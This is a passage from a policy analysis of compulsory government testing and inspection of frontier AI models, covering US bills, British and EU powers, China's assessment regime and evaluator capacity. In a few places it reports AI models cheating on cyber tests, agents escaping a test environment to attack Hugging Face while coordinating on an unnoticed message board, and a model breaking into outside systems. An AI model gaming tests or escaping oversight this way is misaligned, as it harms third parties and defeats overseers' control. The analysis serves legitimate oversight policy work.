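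The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, may return in a different form. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

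*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that senators have been working on. It would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators were considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A developer might satisfy that request with documents, so a duty of care wouldn't necessarily give evaluators access to a model.

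On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in AI testing, but her framework is a set of principles for legislation, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). John Hickenlooper, also a Democrat, wants strong requirements for third-party evaluation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they haven't settled on who should do the testing.

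They will also need Republican help. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Those majorities fall short of the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hold the industry back. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

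### Britain's postponed bill

Britain came close to proposing a testing duty two years earlier. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the new government repeated the aim in softer language in that month's King's Speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would put the companies' voluntary testing commitments into law and make UK AISI independent of his department.

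The UK government planned a short bill that would have required companies to hand over large language models to UK AISI for testing, the Guardian reported in June 2025. Ministers had delayed it, partly to align with the new Trump administration and partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They then discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which made the project slower and far more contentious.

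The government never published a draft, so it is unclear whether developers would have had to wait for results or what would have happened after a bad one. The bill would probably have given UK AISI a law to invoke when it did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. That might not have been enough, because Washington was asking the companies to hold their models back. The episode also shows that governments are most tempted to drop a testing duty when they want investment from the companies it would cover, or goodwill from the country where those companies are based.

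### China's compulsory regime

China has the largest working system of compulsory assessment, requiring security assessments before the public can use many AI services. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company's internal use of a powerful model.

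The provider does the first round of testing itself or hires someone to do it. It then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The application includes the assessment report, the service's terms of use, the rules for labelling training data, the blocked keywords and the test questions. Local officials test the service before the national regulator completes the filing.

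A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set out what the provider had to measure and listed 31 risks, ranging from content that undermines "core socialist values" to discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and inaccurate answers. The provider had to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a third set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit discourages providers from passing by making a model refuse everything remotely sensitive.

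Officials' own tests seem to concentrate on politics. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. Officials also reviewed training data and safety procedures. An employee at one AI company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and took months to pass.

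These tests have little in common with the dangerous-capability testing done by UK AISI and CAISI. Both kinds check whether a model refuses certain requests, but the Chinese standard measures how a finished service responds to ordinary users, while a capability test is meant to show what the model could do for a determined attacker once its safeguards have failed. A model could refuse every question in the Chinese question bank and still be able to break into a power company's network. The 2024 standard told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

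In practice, China requires companies to get approval before launch, although its rules use the terms "assessment" and "filing". The CAC had completed filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, which shows that a government can enforce checks before launch on a large scale. It could handle that many because providers did much of the work, using standard questions with answers that a reviewer could mark quickly. Capability testing is slower and needs scarcer expertise, so the Chinese figures are poor evidence that a Western evaluator could keep up with a similar number of models. The system is better evidence for the worry, shared by many critics of approval, that a state able to block a model for safety reasons can also block it for what it says about the president.

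### What a duty adds

A developer that waits for test results gives its rivals time to launch first, but mandatory testing can make them all wait. It can also stop officials from treating similar models differently. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5, the Anthropic model that the government restricted in June, yet got a very different response. He asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Pentagon. A statute that named the tests and the consequences would make that suspicion easier to check.

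However, the same rules can burden a new company more than a large one. A large company can keep selling its other products while it waits for a review, but a new one may have nothing else to sell. Khan calls compulsory audits and evaluations a potential "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. The burden depends largely on where the threshold for testing is set and who pays for the testing, and OpenAI's proposal specifies neither.

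A legal duty also removes developers' right to withdraw from testing. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". But such a law can still let the government choose not to test. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, an administration friendly to the industry could request almost nothing, and every developer would be in compliance. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the evaluator to test every covered model and publicly report which ones it had tested, though it would still have to keep funding the work.

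Mandatory testing makes the evaluator more independent of the developer, which is the benefit that gets least attention. An agency that needs a developer's permission to see its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if nobody mentions it. With a legal right of access, the agency can publish an embarrassing result and expect to receive the next model anyway. It would still need the developer's goodwill for the conversations between engineers that make testing useful, but not to get the model.

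### Objections and replies

One objection is that any threshold will soon be out of date. Training methods are improving quickly, and a law based on a fixed amount of compute may miss dangerous models while burdening harmless ones. The usual reply is to let a regulator update the threshold, as the American AI Security Act would do by leaving the details to regulations. But this makes it easier to target a particular company, because the regulator could redefine which models are covered. Khan's answer is to rely on ordinary administrative law, which generally requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons before they change a binding requirement. That takes months, which is slow for AI but much faster than waiting for Congress to pass a joint resolution.

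A more serious objection is that the tests aren't good enough to decide whether a company may release a model. Khan points out that loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measurements, and that even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. Models have also cheated in UK AISI's cyber tests. An approval system could therefore give the public false confidence in a dangerous model, or delay a safe one because of a faulty test.

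Tests are more likely to miss a real danger than to report a false one. Testers who watch a model plan and carry out a serious attack know that it can, but testers who fail to get it to do so may have lacked time or skill. Today's tests can therefore justify a temporary block better than they can certify that a model is safe. This favours a law that lets officials stop a release when tests have demonstrated a specific danger, and otherwise lets it proceed without calling the model approved. Sexton accepts that clearing a model is an assessment and not a scientific fact, but in his memo he also wants evaluators to answer "Is this model safe to release?", which they can't yet do reliably.

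Immature tests are a much weaker argument against requiring access. Evaluators improve their methods by working on new models, and a duty to test and report would let them do this without making a company's launch depend on the results. Legislators could start with that duty and add a power to block releases over particular risks as the tests for those risks improved. OpenAI similarly proposes making evaluation compulsory only after CAISI has built up its capacity, although that leaves open who decides when CAISI is ready. A government could postpone the duty indefinitely by never funding the agency properly.

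People across the political spectrum worry that a government could use its power over releases for political ends. It could delay a release by a company whose chief executive had criticised the president, or demand changes to a model's political answers in return for approval. Sexton takes this seriously but replies that the White House already has a veto in practice, as it showed with Fable 5. Its order on that model followed a jailbreak that another company had found and reported to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. A law could at least require such orders to come with evidence, reasons and an end date.

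This reply works only if the new procedure replaces the improvised one. If Congress created an approval system and left the Commerce Department's export controls alone, a president who disliked a company would have two ways to stop its models. Anthropic's draft addresses this by barring every other agency and official from suspending a model, and by leaving the decision to a judge. That would protect a company from an official with a grudge but do less to prevent favouritism, since a judge can act only when the Commerce Department brings a case, and a friendly administration could choose not to.

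## Evaluator capacity, deadlines and delay

Under both OpenAI's proposal and the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government missed the review deadline. With this default outcome, how much either proposal would achieve depends on how many evaluations an agency can complete and how quickly.

### Staff and money

UK AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and is much better resourced than CAISI. The Associated Press' comparison of the two implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute in October. Spread over three years, for example, that would add £40 million a year. The money also has to pay for research and technical standards, so only some of those specialists are available to test a new release.

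CAISI's $10 million came out of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST for the 2026 fiscal year, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the centre's working budget at about $15 million, counting a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees, with nothing left for computing.

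IFP calculated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. The larger figure covers a lot besides testing new American models, such as work on international standards and foreign AI. However, it doesn't include the cost of meeting a legal deadline for every review, which could require spare staff for busy periods.

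The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, close to IFP's lower estimate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Republican congressman Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June the House Science Committee advanced his bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Authorisation only permits the funding, which Congress must then provide through a separate appropriation.

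More money would not immediately produce more evaluators. Khan argues that CAISI's main constraint is the cost of scarce experts and of secure computing for classified work. Special hiring rules could bring people in faster, but developers would still pay them much more. CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. Its director was fired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

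### How long evaluations take

Governments rarely publish the start and end dates of their tests. In 2024, UK AISI's testing tiers ranged from a week or two to several weeks more. Two weeks passed between reports of the White House's request over GPT-5.6 and the model's wider release, but that time included negotiations as well as testing.

Among private testers, METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before launching it in 2023, but was now giving staff and outside groups only days with some models. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. These testing periods are the time developers allowed, which may be much less than testers needed.

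Much of the evaluators' work is hard to speed up. A model's score depends partly on the software and tools around it, so testers have to try several set-ups to find out what it can do. According to IFP, they may then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. This checking is more important because models sometimes cheat.

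### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has five teams, developers submit twelve covered releases each quarter, and each evaluation occupies one team for six weeks. The evaluations require 72 team-weeks, but five teams can supply only 65 in a 13-week quarter, so the backlog grows by seven team-weeks a quarter. After a year it reaches 28 team-weeks, and a developer submitting a new model would wait more than five weeks before testing began.

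A sixth team would raise the supply to 78 team-weeks and stop this steady growth. But developers don't space their launches evenly. If eight models arrived in the same week, the six teams could start on six of them, and the other two would wait six weeks.

The evaluator would miss a 30-day deadline even without a queue, because a six-week evaluation takes one team 42 days. Two teams working in parallel could finish in 21 days if the work could be split evenly, but they would still use six team-weeks, so the evaluator would complete no more evaluations over the quarter. If coordination between the teams added a tenth to the work, the evaluator would need about 79 team-weeks and its backlog would grow twice as fast. Extra teams can't shorten some tests, such as a human uplift study in which volunteers work on a task for four weeks.

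The 60-day maximum in the American AI Security Act would leave 18 days to spare on a six-week evaluation. With only five teams, however, the wait for an available team would grow to 18 days in about six months.

### What happens when time runs out

If a budget cut reduced the five teams to three, they could complete six or seven evaluations a quarter, leaving five or six models unfinished. If the law allows release when time runs out, those models would go on sale without a full test, defeating the purpose of the testing duty. If the law bars release until testing is complete, they would stay in the queue and the wait for a new submission would grow by 11 weeks every quarter, turning the duty into something close to a ban.

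Khan criticises OpenAI's proposal because it would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. The problem may be worse than that, because a worrying result leads to more testing, so a dangerous model is more likely than a harmless one to still be in testing at the deadline. Developers could also make testing less likely to finish in time by submitting models when the evaluator was busy or by answering its questions slowly. A law could discourage this by starting the clock only when the evaluator has a working model and the necessary documents, and by pausing it whenever the developer is late.

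Barring release by default creates a different risk of abuse, because officials could keep a company's product off the market by doing nothing, without having to produce evidence that it was dangerous. But this default also gives developers a strong reason to want a well-funded evaluator. If release is allowed by default, a developer that dislikes testing benefits when Congress cuts the evaluator's budget.

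### The precedent of drug review

American drug companies can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Reviews were slow before 1992, and the companies agreed to pay for faster ones. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge them fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates. By 1997 it was supposed to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. It later shortened the standard target to ten months. These targets put pressure on the FDA, but missing one doesn't allow a company to sell an unapproved drug.

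Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that the number of reviewers explained the faster approvals better than the source of the reviewers' pay. That suggests ordinary public funding could speed up reviews just as well, if Congress provided it.

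The effect on safety is disputed. The General Accounting Office found that 3.47% of new drugs approved in 1993–2000, after the law, were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.10% of those approved in 1985–1992. Withdrawals are so rare that a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later or given a serious safety warning. After FDA staff challenged their data, the researchers published corrections but stood by their conclusion.

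Philipson and colleagues, a group of economists, estimated in the same year that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Both findings could be right, since faster review may have helped patients overall even if the deadlines pushed reviewers into some poor decisions. An AI evaluator with a fixed deadline would face similar pressure, so it would be sensible for its report to list any unfinished tests.

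The comparison has limits. The FDA mostly reviews evidence from trials that companies have already run, whereas AI evaluators do much of the testing themselves. Delay may also hurt AI developers more than drug companies, since 14 months is long enough for rivals to overtake a frontier model. And a developer can change its model a week after approval, which a drug company usually can't do with a drug.

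The FDA also uses the opposite default for clinical trials. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects. Trials involve relatively few people under supervision, so a mistake usually does less harm than it would on the open market. An AI law could likewise let a developer make a limited release to vetted partners if the evaluator misses its deadline, but bar it from publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them once they are public.

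### Ways to shorten the queue

Evaluators could save the most time by not giving every model the full evaluation. In the worked example, suppose each model first gets a screening that takes two team-weeks, and only four of the twelve need the remaining four team-weeks of testing. The total falls from 72 team-weeks to 40, well within the capacity of five teams. Those teams could handle as many as ten full evaluations a quarter. However, the screening might miss something, and it will save less time as models improve, because more of them will show capabilities that call for a closer look.

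IFP expects CAISI to spend most of its early technical effort building tests that can run for many years without major updates, which would later free staff to run evaluations. That looks optimistic for cyber tests, because evaluators may have to keep rebuilding them as models find new ways to cheat.

Fees could pay for more teams. If five frontier developers split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. A leading developer could afford that but a start-up might not, which is a reason to base fees on revenue. The bigger worry is that the evaluator would come to depend on the companies it tests. Fees now pay for most of the FDA's drug review work, and critics say this gives the industry too much influence over the agency's priorities. The 1992 law at least prevented Congress from using fees to replace public money, because the FDA could collect them only if Congress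 kept its own funding above a set level. An AI law could copy that rule and charge an annual levy that didn't depend on evaluation results.

Voluntary contributions are riskier because a company can stop them. IFP wants Congress to create a foundation to let industry and philanthropists support parts of NIST, including CAISI, though it says CAISI's core work would still need public money. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in AI model credits to a new government biosecurity lab, which is separate from UK AISI. Such gifts can be useful for research, but they are a poor way to support testing of whether the donor's next product is dangerous.

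Extensions for cause would help in individual cases. Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic release. The FDA can add three months to its target date when a company submits major new material during a review. An AI evaluator could have a similar right if it named the worrying result or unfinished test that required more time. The law would have to limit the number of extensions. It should also exclude general staff shortages as a reason, because allowing them would bring back the open-ended wait.

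Accredited private firms could do some of the testing. The US government already relies on private assessors to check cloud computing services against federal security standards. If private firms did two of the six team-weeks in the worked example, the government would need 48 team-weeks a quarter instead of 72. Even Khan, who favours government testing, accepts that a mix of government and private testing may make sense as model versions and internal deployments multiply. To keep developers from picking lenient testers, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. The government would still need enough expertise to check the private work.

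### Whether regulation already delays releases

Critics of new testing powers argue that regulation already delays British users' access to AI models. Smith (2026) supports this argument in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* with a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of these releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States.

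The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays to regulation and nine to other problems, such as a shortage of computing power. The total appears to count UK and EU delays separately, since 7% and 11% of 375 releases add up to about 68. GovAI has not put the study through formal peer review. Companies may also find it convenient to publicly blame regulators for a delay that had several causes.

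Even if the researchers judged every case correctly, the study provides little evidence about mandatory testing. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and did not become enforceable until after the study ended. Britain had no testing duty. The comparison with the United States also cannot detect delays that affected every country equally, so the study would not have counted a worldwide launch that a developer postponed to finish government tests.

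The percentages also count minor and major releases equally. The UK never had to wait for the model then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was ranked highest, although developers there could use the model immediately. Meta had the highest rates of delay, at about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU. Across the four companies, delays generally became less common over time, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

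The difference between Britain and the EU is more useful for designing a testing law. Their data protection rules are broadly similar, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules applied to language models. Uncertainty can evidently delay a launch even under similar laws. A testing duty with published requirements and a firm deadline would reduce that uncertainty, but developers would still have to wait for the tests, and ministers can't use the 7% figure to estimate how many would launch elsewhere first.

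## Powers to demand access at any time

Under an inspection power, a developer submits nothing before most launches, but it faces a fine if it refuses a regulator's demand for information or access. The European Union has been able to enforce such a power since 2 August 2026. Britain debated throughout the autumn whether to create one, and the resulting bill probably covers only part of the problem.

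### The EU's powers, article by article

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, ask a developer for the technical documents that the Act already obliges the developer to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can talk to the developer first, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask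 the Commission to send a request.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can do this if the information it obtained under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, and in that case it does not have to request documents first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, so a shortage of staff in Brussels need not prevent an evaluation.

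The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts to a model and receive its answers, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or versions of the model without safeguards. The wording is probably broad enough to include both, but a developer could argue that ordinary API access is sufficient, and the AI Office would have to explain why it needed more.

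Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer meet its obligations or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also request that the developer reduce it. Ignoring any of these requests can lead to a fine. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding and close the matter.

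Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only when turnover is below €500 million. Refusing access is a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model was dangerous, which would be hard to do without access. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and give the developer a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

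### The first information requests

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. It had sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic received these requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment to attack the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model getting into three outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had already read the documents the companies chose to disclose and found them insufficient.

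The companies had decided how much to voluntarily disclose to the public, but the AI Office's inspection power allowed it to request the rest and threaten a fine. Information requests produce documents and written answers, however, which the office has to judge without having tested the models itself.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, partly because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The AI Office could reply that once a model is on the market, its developer must manage systemic risks throughout the model's life, which arguably includes any further tests. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, the office will have little power over unreleased models, even though the British and American evaluators do some of their most useful work on those.

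### What happened with Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Britain's voluntary arrangement gave UK AISI much earlier access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than the EU got. Anthropic announced the model, which has unusually strong cyber capabilities, in April and offered it only to vetted organisations. UK AISI was one of a handful of bodies that had it before its release, as a minister told the House of Lords in June.

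The AI Office appears to have had no access that spring. On 11 May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access in concrete terms, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. OpenAI was more forthcoming, and the EU secured access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model that month. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* reports that at the start of June the Commission was still welcoming "potential future access" and expected any access to go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

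ENISA received a later version, Mythos 5, in September. Anthropic had proposed giving the agency access in late May, but the two sides negotiated for months over its type and scope, and the American restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

This comparison is weak evidence on whether agreements work better than laws. The Commission couldn't enforce its powers in the spring, whereas UK AISI had been testing Anthropic's models by agreement for some time. ENISA got its access less than six weeks after those powers took effect, so the threat of a fine may have helped. But Washington had also eased its restrictions by then, although foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain. The Commission itself publicly credited "constructive engagement".

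In early September neither ENISA nor UK AISI had the next version, Mythos 5.1, although the Commission could by then fine a developer for refusing access. If nobody outside the United States had the model, as Anthropic told UK AISI, it probably wasn't on the EU market, and the AI Office had little legal basis for demanding it. A developer can therefore avoid an EU inspection by keeping its most dangerous model out of the EU, although it would lose sales there.

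### Britain's cyber bill

Britain's debate was over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, before AI agents started breaking into other organisations' systems. The bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which since 2018 have required essential services such as energy and health to protect their computer systems. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list clauses on financial penalties, appeals and regulators' powers to require information. Those powers were meant for companies that run or supply essential services, but in the summer of 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to extend them to AI.

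According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, cited events such as the Hugging Face attack when he proposed three amendments on UK AISI's statutory powers. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) lists one of his amendments, which would require digital service providers to follow guidance from UK AISI and the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, when they rely on AI products. That would have given the institute influence over how British companies used AI, but no right to test a model.

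Other peers wanted to go further. In the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones refers to a proposed clause titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Judging by its title, the clause would have made the institute a regulator as well as a tester. Baroness Kidron asked whether the bill covered AI developers at all, and proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its definition of a digital service to find out whether the government thought large language models and AI agents were already included.

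In early September, the government refused to give UK AISI these powers. At the time, ministers were exploring a different power, to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October, the government promised to explore strengthening the bill against loss of control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later, it tabled its own amendment.

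Accounts of that amendment differ sharply. Smith, writing five days after ministers tabled it, thought it would give them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. She argued that the bill could cover a model's developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company used the model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest measure to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

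The clause's trigger supports the modest reading. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, written after MPs debated the bill in November, the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon would not meet that condition if it had not caused an incident. Nor would a developer's refusal to share its next model with UK AISI. Smith may be right about which companies the clause could reach, including foreign ones, but officials would apparently need an incident before they could use the clause against those companies.

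Some doubt remains about the scope of the power. The government plans to fill in the details through secondary legislation after consulting the industry, and those rules could make the power broader or narrower in practice. The minister responsible also could not give an example of what the clause would capture when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for one, and said he might have to write to her.

Another set of government amendments could put commercial pressure on developers. They would let a minister order an essential service to stop using, remove or modify a supplier's product if the minister considered this necessary and proportionate to deal with a national security risk. This would apply even if the supplier was based outside Britain. A minister might, for example, tell a power company not to use a model whose developer had refused to let UK AISI test it. But the order would bind the power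 company, not the developer, which could accept the lost sale and still refuse testing.

The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A week later, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming". Even if it becomes law with the AI clause intact, UK AISI will need a developer's permission to run an ordinary test before release.

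### What the Commons committee wants instead

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion about the law in its November report, *Guardrails for growth*. According to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law, the report lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether its models meet it.

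The committee proposes a separate AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator with powers well beyond inspection. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks its developer could not control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". Any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment, including when an old model gets powerful new tools.

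Ministers have not adopted this plan. According to 10 Downing Street, the Prime Minister called at the end of November for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks. In the meantime, companies could still decline UK AISI's checks.

### Whether the tester should hold the powers

Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. In the EU, the AI Office can both test a model and start the process that leads to a fine or a recall.

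Letting the body that tests models also demand access to them saves time. A tester who sees a model behave strangely may need its training records that week, while the developer still has the same version running. If another body holds the power to demand them, the tester must first persuade its officials, who need enough expertise to judge whether the request is reasonable. Few people have that expertise, so a new British regulator would have to recruit from much the same group as UK AISI, and might weaken the institute by hiring its staff. Without such experts, the regulator would probably approve whatever the institute asked for, and separating the roles would achieve little.

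One argument for separating testing from enforcement is that UK AISI helps developers find and fix holes in their safeguards. If it could also fine them, it might one day have to judge whether a safeguard its own staff had helped design was good enough. It would also have a stake in defending its first findings, whereas a separate regulator could check whether the tests were sound before acting on the results. Developers have a reason to prefer separation too, because an engineer may be more willing to discuss a half-understood failure with someone who cannot punish the company for it.

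To protect that candour, a law could limit what the testers pass on, for instance by letting the regulator see test results but not notes of conversations with engineers. The testers would then need an exception for immediate danger, and the developer's lawyers would scrutinise its scope.

The powers could also be divided as they are in aviation. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel people to give evidence and can examine wreckage and records, but it cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. UK AISI could similarly have its own legal right to models and information, so it would no longer need a company's permission or have to wait for a regulator to ask on its behalf. A regulator or court would penalise developers that refused and decide what to do about dangerous results.

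The comparison isn't exact, since accident investigators usually arrive after the damage is done, while a bad test result could stop a developer from launching a model. Companies would therefore still be guarded with the testers. But the arguments against giving UK AISI enforcement powers are mostly about the power to punish, so they are little reason to deny it a right of access.

### Inspection compared with a release duty

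An inspection power would require far fewer tests. In the earlier example, inspecting three of the quarter's twelve models would take 18 team-weeks, compared with 72 for testing all of them. The teams could spend much longer on each model and still have time for research. Developers of the other nine could launch without waiting, and the law would not need a rule for what happens when a review deadline passes.

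Inspection can also cover models that a developer uses internally and never plans to release. A regulator could ask how many agents are running, what they can connect to and who is watching them, and then send someone to check. It wouldn't have to decide whether an upgrade counted as a new model, because it could inspect either version. But the law has to cover internal use. The AI Act's exclusion for research and development makes it uncertain whether the EU's powers do, and the British clause depends on an incident.

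The main weakness of these powers is that a regulator can't use them until it learns that a model or a problem exists, whereas a duty to submit models for testing before release brings each covered model to the evaluator. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they exchanged messages on a board that nobody had noticed. This went on for several days according to Mondaq and for months according to Business Standard. If the company running the agents didn't know, a regulator would have had no reason to demand the records.

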